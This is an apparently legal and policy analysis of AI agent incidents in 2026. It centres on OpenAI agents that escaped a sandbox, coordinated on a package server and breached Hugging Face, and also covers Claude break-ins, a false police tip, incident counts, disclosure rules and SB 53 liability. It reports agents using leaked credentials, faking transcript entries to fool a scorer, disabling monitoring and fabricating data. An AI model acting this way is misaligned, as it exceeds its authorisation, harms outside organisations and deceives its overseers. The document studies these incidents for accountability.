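In the mildest cases, a model did more than its task allowed without breaking into anything. The GitHub posting is one example. Another is an April incident recorded by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. Anthropic had instructed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to escape a sandbox and send a researcher a message. The model did both, then posted details of its escape on several public websites. According to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Anthropic described most of the cases in its October report as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. In some of them, Claude used link-shortening services to get round limits in its own web tools, as Khaama Press' *Anthropic Reports AI Misbehavior on US Government Websites* notes.

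Unauthorised access is more serious, and the break-ins are clear examples. Anthropic's October report adds cases in which Claude exploited basic software flaws to run commands on other organisations' servers. According to Cross, an OpenAI agent used credentials it had found online to access Census Bureau data.

Some allegations have not been tested in court. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, a November 2026 suit against five developers, four organisations allege that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. They cite a New York Times article about OpenAI's models. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, which is among the counsel in this suit, brought an earlier one over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI called that earlier suit "completely without merit".

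The Georgia incident is a borderline case. Claude was collecting public data for an internal statistics project when it learned from an archived web page that the state's online dashboard issued access tokens, digital credentials for requesting data. Without being told to, it requested a token and used it to retrieve figures normally available for a fee, according to CBS News' *Anthropic AI bot accessed public Georgia voter data, officials say*. Curi and Isenstadt attributed the claim that it had bypassed a paywall to both Georgia officials and Anthropic. But the Georgia secretary of state's office said the data was available through its free public Data Hub, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026). If the office is right, it is hard to say what barrier the model crossed. Unusually, Anthropic described the event more harshly than the supposed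 victim did.

Concealment appears less often in the record. Anthropic wrote that Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions in the four break-ins. That assessment does not cover AISI's exercise, in which Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity after someone challenged its code, so citing it as a description of the model in general would overstate it. Anthropic later questioned Mythos 5 about the PyPI attack and found it more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see the answer.

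The Philadelphia tip is the clearest example of a false statement to an outsider, and the invented identities in AISI's exercise are the most sustained. Such statements can do harm without any break-in, for example by wasting investigators' time or persuading a volunteer to approve malicious code. Another kind of misconduct is disabling or evading the tools a developer uses to monitor its model.

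### Why the count is a minimum

Anthropic's figures do not give a reliable rate for these incidents. Before Anthropic widened its search, the figures were six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Afterwards they were seven out of roughly 481 million, or about one in 69 million. Both rates count nearly all the same runs, but they differ almost three-thousandfold because Anthropic changed the set of records it was searching. Neither set resembles ordinary use. In the exercises that led to the break-ins, the models had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products.

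The number of incidents is also uncertain because searches can miss them. The first search missed an entire set of relevant runs. The second relied on Claude to review what the first pass had flagged, and Claude may have overlooked some incidents. Anthropic found that a type of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the PyPI attack, because the monitor would have wrongly concluded from Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A model reviewing old transcripts could make the same mistake.

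What a developer reports also depends on how severe it thinks an incident must be to mention. By 10 September, Anthropic had said that its wider search had found nothing else as severe as the four break-ins. Later that month, it discovered the false tip and other unauthorised actions on government websites. Anthropic considers these less severe, so they do not contradict its earlier statement, but they show that the statement did not cover every time Claude had acted on an outside system without permission.

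Even a complete list of runs would not measure harm. Four of Opus 4.7's runs affected a single organisation, while one run by Mythos 5 put malicious code on 15 systems. The developer's logs record what the model sent and received, but may contain little about what the affected organisation later spent or lost. A plaintiff with one documented break-in does not need an incident rate, because negligence concerns a particular injury, but a regulator arguing that a model is unacceptably dangerous in general would need much better data.

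The table also can't be used to rank developers by safety. Half of its rows concern Anthropic's own tests and projects, partly because Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found. A company that searched less would have a shorter list. Outsiders can fill only some of the gaps. For example, the research laboratory Transluce recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on the US Education Department's website by agents presumably linked to OpenAI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

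## The Hugging Face breach, from four accounts

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is the best documented of the incidents in which models attacked outside systems. The victim, the developer, a team of outside researchers and the State of California have each published an account. Most of what is known about the weeks before the breach comes from the technical report OpenAI issued on 26 August.

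### The weeks before

OpenAI's agents worked in sandboxes, and many of them installed software packages from the same server inside the company's research network. On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking whoever had a missing file to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, using the server as a message board, which OpenAI had not intended.

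By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. Separately that month, agents found Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed online. One agent used a token to look for a file, and others used tokens to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence connecting the repository to the later breach.

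On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package server. The test measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym. They saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test.

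The agents carried on until the volume of their activity knocked the server out late on 4 July. This time, responders found that the agents had taken it over. The responders took the server offline, replaced it, withdrew the shared credential that the agents had exploited, and reported the flaw to the software's developer. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again at six minutes past midnight on 8 July.

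### The attack

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, each meant to work alone, and had unintentionally given many of them unsolvable tasks. One of these agents found a new way to leave messages on the replacement server and asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined this message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR published with Redwood Research.

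The agents soon worked out how to generate the correct answers to their tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, so they looked for a way to fool it. One agent took charge of much of this work and handed out assignments, which others passed on. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, and the agents could have passed by simply submitting the answers.

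On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to disclose internal files, and that afternoon another agent began running its own commands on the servers. By then about 700 agents had joined the attack. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one process on a Hugging Face server to having administrator access in several of the company's computing clusters. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

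### Disclosure and discovery

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and did not know which model was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

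An alert on 19 July about an attack on OpenAI's internal systems led the company to its own agents. After attacking Hugging Face, the agents had gained administrator access to these systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. While cleaning up on 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identified this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

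OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible for the breach. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI blamed a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" one. In August, OpenAI described the more capable model as a research prototype it had never intended to release. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and a plaintiff would want to know which description OpenAI's staff were using when they planned the tests.

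Hugging Face published a longer reconstruction on 27 July. According to the extract in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, it covers about 17,600 actions by the attacker between 9 and 13 July, which the company recovered partly from logs on a code sandbox the agents had used. The METR and OpenAI reports followed on 26 August, and California sued in November.

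### Who wrote the accounts

| Account | Records the authors used | Who chose and paid them | What they could not check or left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 and 27 July | Its own security records and the attacker's recovered logs | Company staff, with outside forensic specialists it engaged | Events inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Its own logs, alerts, agent transcripts and training records | Company staff, with advisers including CrowdStrike | How its staff handled the early warnings, which it is still reviewing |
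| Wijk and colleagues, 26 August | About 1,300 agent transcripts, a copy of the message board, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | OpenAI invited them; it paid no fee but gave them about $400,000 of free computing credits | OpenAI's safeguards and response, and almost everything before 7 July |
| California Attorney General, 16 November | Public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, by the state's description of what OpenAI supplied | State lawyers | The full set of incidents and OpenAI's internal decisions |

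The four accounts are not all independent. OpenAI supplied all the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read, and they took some technical details of the break-in from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines. If the state's description of OpenAI's response to its subpoenas is right, the state's lawyers also had to rely heavily on what OpenAI had already published. The best corroboration comes from the two companies, because each recorded its own side of the attack. OpenAI dated the first disclosure of files from Hugging Face's servers to 04:38 on 11 July, and the last action Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 on 13 July. That interval, about two days and ten hours, fits Hugging Face's statement that the agents were inside for roughly two and a half days.

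Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined two METR employees under a contract with METR, and the three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Redwood did not carry out a separate investigation. On 27 August, the day after the report came out, Greenblatt (2026) published a summary under the same title, which gives the study period as 7 to 13 July. The full report gives the start date, which OpenAI chose, as 26 June. The discrepancy made little difference because the three saw only one transcript from before the server's replacement on 6 July.

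OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They acknowledged that they took account of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future when drafting and editing the report, but they stood by their findings. A lawyer who calls the report independent should expect questions about both points.

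Another weakness was that the three relied on AI agents for most of the reading, because many transcripts were too long for a person to read in the time available. The agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught several errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, although they saw no specific case of this.

### What the agents did

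The accounts' figures largely agree, allowing for differences in what each one counted. Hugging Face counted actions against its systems and those used to prepare the attack, while Wijk and colleagues counted agents and messages. Both sets of figures peak on 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reproduces the daily totals, which show 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 actions on that day.

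Hugging Face's account of the damage sounds milder than OpenAI's. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names suggested a connection to hacking tests. OpenAI added that the agents had downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's private network and internal messaging. Both accounts can be true, since Hugging Face was describing customer content and OpenAI the whole intrusion. A customer deciding whether to sue would look to Hugging Face's account, while OpenAI's is more relevant to Hugging Face's own losses.

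The attack affected others besides Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that the agents had taken over a computing environment that someone had rented from the cloud company Modal, and used it to launch parts of the attack. They also used another person's account on an unnamed storage service. Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to sue, but he cannot make that decision for the people whose environment or account the agents used.

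The accounts disagree more seriously about the agents' attempts to falsify their records. The agents had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of their set, and judged all of them to be small, obvious tests. They also noted that an agent's steps in setting up a fake remained visible in its transcript, which may be what OpenAI had in mind. If the transcripts are used in court, someone will still have to explain which parts are reliable.

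### Why they did it

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. Fortune (2026) drew the same conclusion from Hugging Face's reconstruction. Wijk and colleagues partly disagreed, concluding that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, because many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 percent. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications closely and considered the two motives hard to separate. Hugging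 Face seems to have become less certain. The blogger Philipp Dubach noted in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that an edit to its account had replaced a stronger statement about answer keys with one about apparent connections.

Judging by their reasoning, many agents understood that they were exceeding their instructions. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another decided that the activity was malicious and did not take part. Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none that had tried.

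The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as strongly believing there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. That belief is about the company, and the agents' reasoning could not confirm or refute it.

For a negligence claim, the fact that the agents were working on impossible tasks matters much more than whether they were after answers or information about the scorer. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. The test's creators estimated that between 30 and 40 percent of the targets could not be attacked in the intended way. When OpenAI looked back through its training records, it also found that the prototype had probed its surroundings more as training went on, and had sometimes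 earned rewards for doing so. A court would want to know how much of this OpenAI's staff knew before they started the tests on 7 July.

### What OpenAI's staff could have noticed

The agents' conduct helps to show what harm occurred and what caused it, but a negligence claim against OpenAI depends on whether its people took reasonable care. The warnings they received and how they responded are therefore the most important facts for deciding fault.

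OpenAI conceded in August that "with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. Its staff saw some of those signals at the time. A team saw forbidden internet access in May, responders saw the message board on 27 June, and others found the server takeover on 5 July. It is less clear when anyone at OpenAI learned that agents had used Hugging Face tokens in May. If staff knew then, they had a warning involving the eventual victim. If they found out only while reconstructing events after the breach, that is more evidence about the quality of OpenAI's monitoring than about anyone's decision to continue.

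OpenAI has a reasonable defence of its actions in early July. Its responders closed the route they had found, and the agents then escaped through a separate flaw that nobody had known about. OpenAI also wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response did not then know about the message board or grasp its significance. This may explain why they allowed the tests to resume, but it leaves open why they did not know, since responders had identified the board more than a week earlier.

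A plaintiff could also use OpenAI's plans for improvement. OpenAI wrote that the monitoring it has since introduced, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It already used such monitoring, though mainly on agents that wrote code for its staff and less on research tests, so the precaution was available in some form. It is harder to say how well the monitoring would have worked in July, because OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

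None of the four accounts explains why the staff acted as they did. OpenAI's terms kept Wijk and colleagues from assessing its safeguards or its response. OpenAI left its handling of the warnings to a separate review, which was unfinished when OpenAI published its account. Hugging Face could see only its own side of the breach. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has refused to provide detailed information about its incidents.

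The answers are probably in ordinary company records. The on-call team's messages and incident ticket from 27 June should show what the responders knew about the board, whether anyone proposed stopping the test, and why they decided against it. Records of the May observation would show who received it. The approval to resume on 7 July is perhaps the most valuable document, because it should show who gave it and what risks they considered. A court would also need the network logs available to staff in May and June, to separate what staff could have seen then from what investigators worked out later. CrowdStrike's work might help, but OpenAI wrote that it had hired the firm to assist its lawyers, which could give it grounds to keep some of that work confidential.

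Until those records come out, the two sides can describe the same events very differently. In the post accompanying its August report, OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", which implies that the danger first became apparent in July. This is consistent with its description of the breach as the first known case of a group of agents mounting an unauthorised attack. The Attorney General's phrase, "entirely foreseeable", implies that there were earlier warnings. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment despite knowing they were dangerous, and that it "ignored or missed" signs of escape in the preceding weeks. These claims are unproven, and OpenAI has replied that the suit singles it out.

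OpenAI's own chronology supports the state by showing that staff had seen agents get out of their sandboxes well before July. But it undermines the state's allegation that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's August account, its own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and Hugging Face, which did not know who had attacked it, supplied the confirmation a day later.

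"Ignored or missed" also doesn't distinguish between seeing a warning and carrying on, as the on-call staff arguably did on 27 June, and failing to notice it. Someone who didn't notice may have been careless or may have had no realistic chance of noticing.

The phrase "warning shot" could hurt OpenAI in any later case because it shows that the company had publicly acknowledged the danger by 26 August, whatever its staff should have understood in June. The agent that got past an internet filter during an OpenAI training run did it 25 days later, on 20 September.

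## How reports are made, checked and required

According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected the agent's escape on 20 September within minutes, but the training run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). No court has tested this allegation. If it is right, most of the delay came after detection, when someone had to look at the evidence and decide what to do. Any report of misbehaviour depends on a series of such decisions, and the developer's own staff make most of them.

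### From detection to publication

OpenAI had published a procedure for these decisions on 16 September, four days before the escape, after criticism over an episode it had not disclosed. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective had found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI officials knew that agents had taken over the wiki and chose not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report described in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

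The framework covers misalignment, which *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) describes as a model's goals or actions diverging from human intentions and values. OpenAI will report events including unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and spontaneous coordination between AI systems, according to *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (AFP, 2026). An event can qualify at any stage from development to deployment, even if it harmed nobody and is not part of a pattern. The wiki takeover would therefore probably qualify today, as would the message board that OpenAI's agents built in May.

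OpenAI's incident response plan relies on automated monitoring, employees and user feedback to detect incidents, according to Blockport's summary in *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Under the September framework, any employee may flag a suspected case for OpenAI's safety and alignment teams to review, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.

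Both routes have weaknesses. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, KPBS reported. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, which, if true, would make staff less likely to flag problems. In its reply to the suit, OpenAI cites the new framework as one of its steps to understand and address misalignment.

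OpenAI's senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether a flagged case needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The company aims to publish a case that is "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases take longer, and OpenAI expects most of these to involve third parties. The deadlines are therefore least likely to apply to the cases that would most interest a plaintiff, such as a break-in at another company. An employee who wants a case published but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership, but nobody outside OpenAI takes part in the decision.

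These deadlines apply to publication, but a company whose passwords an agent has copied needs to be told privately and at once. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had started working with Hugging Face immediately and disclosed the breach publicly the next day. But it was still notifying parties its models had affected "in less significant ways".

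OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends. It may also report a behaviour that it has not yet fully corrected, as Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* notes. But security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. Responsible disclosure, which means giving the owner of faulty software time to repair it before publicising the flaw, is a good reason to wait. Legal obligations are harder for outsiders to assess, especially when the company is defending several lawsuits.

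OpenAI released six reports along with the framework, between 38 and 114 days after it discovered the cases. It had discovered one on 9 August, another on 9 July and several on 25 May. The earliest event dates from October 2025. OpenAI disclosed the 20 September escape more quickly, within five days, which met even the shortest of its new limits.

One of the six reports shows that a minor case can still involve an outsider. While looking for earnings figures, a model searched public code on GitHub for exposed API keys (credentials for using an online service) and used one without authorisation. When it couldn't retrieve the figures, it made them up and gave them to the user. The key's owner might have wanted to know that it had been used.

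### Checks from outside

To verify a developer's report, outsiders need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system it ran in, and information about the tools it used, but few get all three.

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a developer with continuing access to its staff and records. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed in September 2026 to accept them. An evaluator who was present when staff received an alert might come closest to providing an independent record of what they knew at the time, which is very hard to reconstruct later. But the company would still control the evaluator's access. It might also insist on a right to remove confidential material before publication, as OpenAI did with the METR team it invited in after the Hugging Face breach.

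A company that commissions investigators after an event can also limit what they examine. OpenAI's terms for the METR team left out the company's safeguards and its response to the event, the subjects that matter most for negligence.

Government institutes such as AISI test the model itself. Their results can cast doubt on a developer's system card, as AISI's simulated attacks did, and can do so before the model is on sale. But AISI is not a regulator, and a test cannot show whether a developer's staff ignored a warning. Testing also cannot confirm a particular incident without the developer's records.

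A victim's logs are valuable because the developer did not write them. Hugging Face used its logs to find two flaws in the software that processed its datasets. One exposed local files, including credentials, and the other let the attacker run arbitrary code on one of the company's working servers. But when Hugging Face first disclosed the attack, it could not identify the models behind it. Victims also have their own interests, since such an account tells customers about weaknesses in the victim's security. Other victims may have nothing to publish. Neither of the organisations Anthropic first contacted about its break-ins had noticed them.

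Independent researchers can investigate and publish without anyone's permission. Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues rebuilt deleted pages of DSEwiki from the site's edit history, and OpenAI confirmed the episode the day after they published. The Business Times lists an intrusion into RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, among the incidents that OpenAI acknowledged only after third parties had reported them. But researchers can work only from what agents leave in public view, so Von Arx's team would have found nothing if the agents had used a private server. Researchers also cannot see what the developer told the agents to do, which makes it difficult to assign fault.

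State investigators can demand documents by subpoena, and California had served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI by 2 October 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In their complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state's lawyers say they received "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. Either way, the state sued without the details it had asked for, so a subpoena evidently does not guarantee a quick answer.

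Illinois's SB 315 adds a different check by requiring audits. Audits have an advantage over most of the other methods because they do not depend on an incident having come to light. An auditor might find, for example, that on-call staff had no rule for deciding when to stop a test. But auditors usually examine a company's procedures and a sample of its records, so they could easily miss an escape that nobody had recorded. They are also unlikely to reconstruct a complicated attack in the depth that Hugging Face or the METR team did.

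### The 27 and the 80

California's complaint says OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by the time the state sued, but had told state investigators of more than 80. The state blames the uncertainty about the true number on OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". OpenAI replies that it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" since July to deal with misaligned models, including publishing two detailed reports and notifying affected organisations.

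Different definitions of an incident could explain much of the gap. "Loss of control" might mean that an agent broke into another company, or only that it reached the internet from a sandbox and did nothing further. OpenAI has said that it used to treat misalignment "largely as a research question" and report it in publications such as system cards, whereas it handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident. An escape that affected nobody outside the company might therefore have been published as part of a test result, or not at all. If an investigator later asked for every case in which an agent exceeded its limits, the total would include that escape.

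The total also depends on what counts as one incident. AISI could have described its July exercise as one incident, as 10 runs or as 19 unsanctioned actions. According to one of OpenAI's September reports, an unreleased model had written summaries of its own work that included instructions to ignore developer messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries (a number apparently unrelated to the 27 in the complaint) and reported them as a single case. Counting each summary separately would have added 26 incidents to the total.

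Another possible explanation is that OpenAI told the state about cases it was still investigating, but this becomes less convincing as time passes. By 16 November the framework was two months old, and the 12-business-day limit had expired for any case discovered in September or the first half of October that needed only a minor investigation. If OpenAI was also applying the framework to older cases, many of the unpublished ones should have been complex, recent or outside its criteria. A list of the date, model and affected party for each case would show which of these applied, but the Attorney General's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

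The figure of 80 counts cases that OpenAI itself reported, "not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks", according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The Attorney General has added to confusion about the figure. His complaint says that OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing, but his office calls the Hugging Face breach "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", and he called it "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted by CNA.

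Unlike "loss of control", the term "cyber incident" suggests an attack on someone's computers. In April, for example, OpenAI told a group of agents to complete a workbook using only local files, and one of them uploaded the files to a public website so the others could fetch them. The agents disobeyed their instructions and exposed the files, but they didn't attack anyone. A plaintiff who treated all 80 cases as attacks would claim more than the state does in its own complaint.

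### What the law requires

OpenAI wrote its framework voluntarily and can change it. The rules in the table are binding, except for the EU's code of practice, which developers choose to sign. New York's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act reporting duty discussed here applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones.

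| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority such as the police | Exempt from public records requests; anonymised annual summaries from 2027 | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
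| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Reports go to the state; the office publishes annual reports of its own | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Authorities must protect confidential information | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
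| EU code of practice | As in the Act, with serious cybersecurity breaches listed separately | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As in the Act | As in the Act | None of its own; signatories use it to show that they comply with the Act |

California's reporting deadline is counted from when the developer discovers the incident, and the code's deadline is counted from when the developer becomes aware of it. A company that never searches its old test runs may therefore never face a deadline. Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed for at least six months, so a 72-hour limit would have made no difference during that time.

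These rules also mainly cover harm that has already happened. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers also report "near misses", meaning harms that did not materialise, and share them with governments, other participating developers and independent experts. It also proposed that reports cover safety procedures that failed or that a developer never adopted. A report of that kind about the message board in June would have given regulators a chance to ask questions before the attack. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) likewise defines an incident to include an event that could have caused harm.

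OpenAI has said that nobody has a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI has signed the EU code, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but acknowledges that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not fit cleanly into any of the code's categories. The Hugging Face breach looks much more like the "serious cybersecurity breach" that a signatory must report within five days. OpenAI could still argue that it did not have to report the breach, because the AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI says that the main model involved was an internal one. Any report would have gone to officials, not the public.

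SB 53 requires large developers, whether or not an incident has occurred, to publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May, partly to show how its practices meet the California law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists investigations of critical safety incidents among the sources the company may use when it assesses risk. The Attorney General can seek the same $1 million penalty for failing to follow a framework as for failing to file a required report. The state could therefore have a claim if OpenAI's staff departed from the framework in June or July, even if the breach itself was not reportable.

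### Was a report due on the Hugging Face breach?

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI described the main model in the attack as "comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol", so it very probably meets this threshold. OpenAI never released the model, but the law also covers internal use. It is harder to determine whether the attack meets the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which lists four kinds of event.

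Two of the categories require a death or bodily injury. One covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves, and the other covers loss of control of a model. The breach was a loss of control in any ordinary sense, and the statute does not define the phrase more narrowly. But no published account mentions an injury, so neither category applies.

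The definition also includes harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have behaved in one of several listed ways. The agents' behaviour fits the list well, because the list includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. But the damage is far below the threshold. Apart from the five datasets the agents accessed, Hugging Face reported no effect on its customer-facing models, datasets or software packages. A lawyer could argue that even minor harm counts once such a risk begins to materialise, but on that reading the figures of 50 people and $1 billion would hardly matter.

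The best argument for a report concerns deception. An incident also qualifies if a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The agents used deceptive techniques when they faked entries in their own transcripts. It is less clear that they meant to subvert OpenAI's monitoring, because their target was the scorer they expected to check for cheating, though such a check is arguably a form of monitoring. OpenAI could reply that a scorer only grades a test, that this check was not switched on, and that no attempt it observed had altered the logs its monitors ultimately see. The state could answer that the statute is about what the model was trying to do and does not require it to succeed. But the METR team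 judged the faked entries to be small, obvious tests, which makes them weak evidence of a serious attempt.

The exception for evaluations probably would not help OpenAI. ExploitGym is an evaluation, but its purpose is to measure whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI did not design the exercise to test whether agents would falsify their records.

The last element, an increase in catastrophic risk, is the hardest for the state to prove. The statute requires the deception itself to demonstrate the increased risk, but the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly by using exposed credentials and software flaws. About 700 agents took part in the cyberattack, which OpenAI itself called unprecedented, and a similar attack on a hospital or a power grid could be far more destructive. The faked entries deceived nobody, so they add little to what the attack already showed. The state's best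 response is that agents capable of such an attack become much more dangerous if they can also hide it from their developer.

On the published facts, OpenAI probably did not have to report the breach under SB 53, although the state has an arguable case under the deception category. If that category applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report the incident after discovering it. Its staff connected the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so the report would have been due by 4 August. OpenAI could argue for a later deadline if it found the faked transcripts only during its investigation, but it had described them publicly by 26 August, so the latest plausible deadline would be 10 September.

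The public cannot find out from the state whether OpenAI filed a report anyway. Hugging Face could have reported the incident itself, since SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public.

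## Foreseeability and reasonable care

A court hearing a negligence claim over the Hugging Face breach would ask whether a reasonable developer would have anticipated harm of that general kind, and whether OpenAI took reasonable care to prevent it. It would not need to settle whether SB 53 required a report. A plaintiff would say that agents taking a hacking test got onto the internet and broke into a company's computers, which sounds predictable. OpenAI could make the harm sound like a freak accident by saying that hundreds of agents, each meant to work alone, had organised themselves through a package server and attacked a company to learn how a scorer worked.

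### How specific foresight must be

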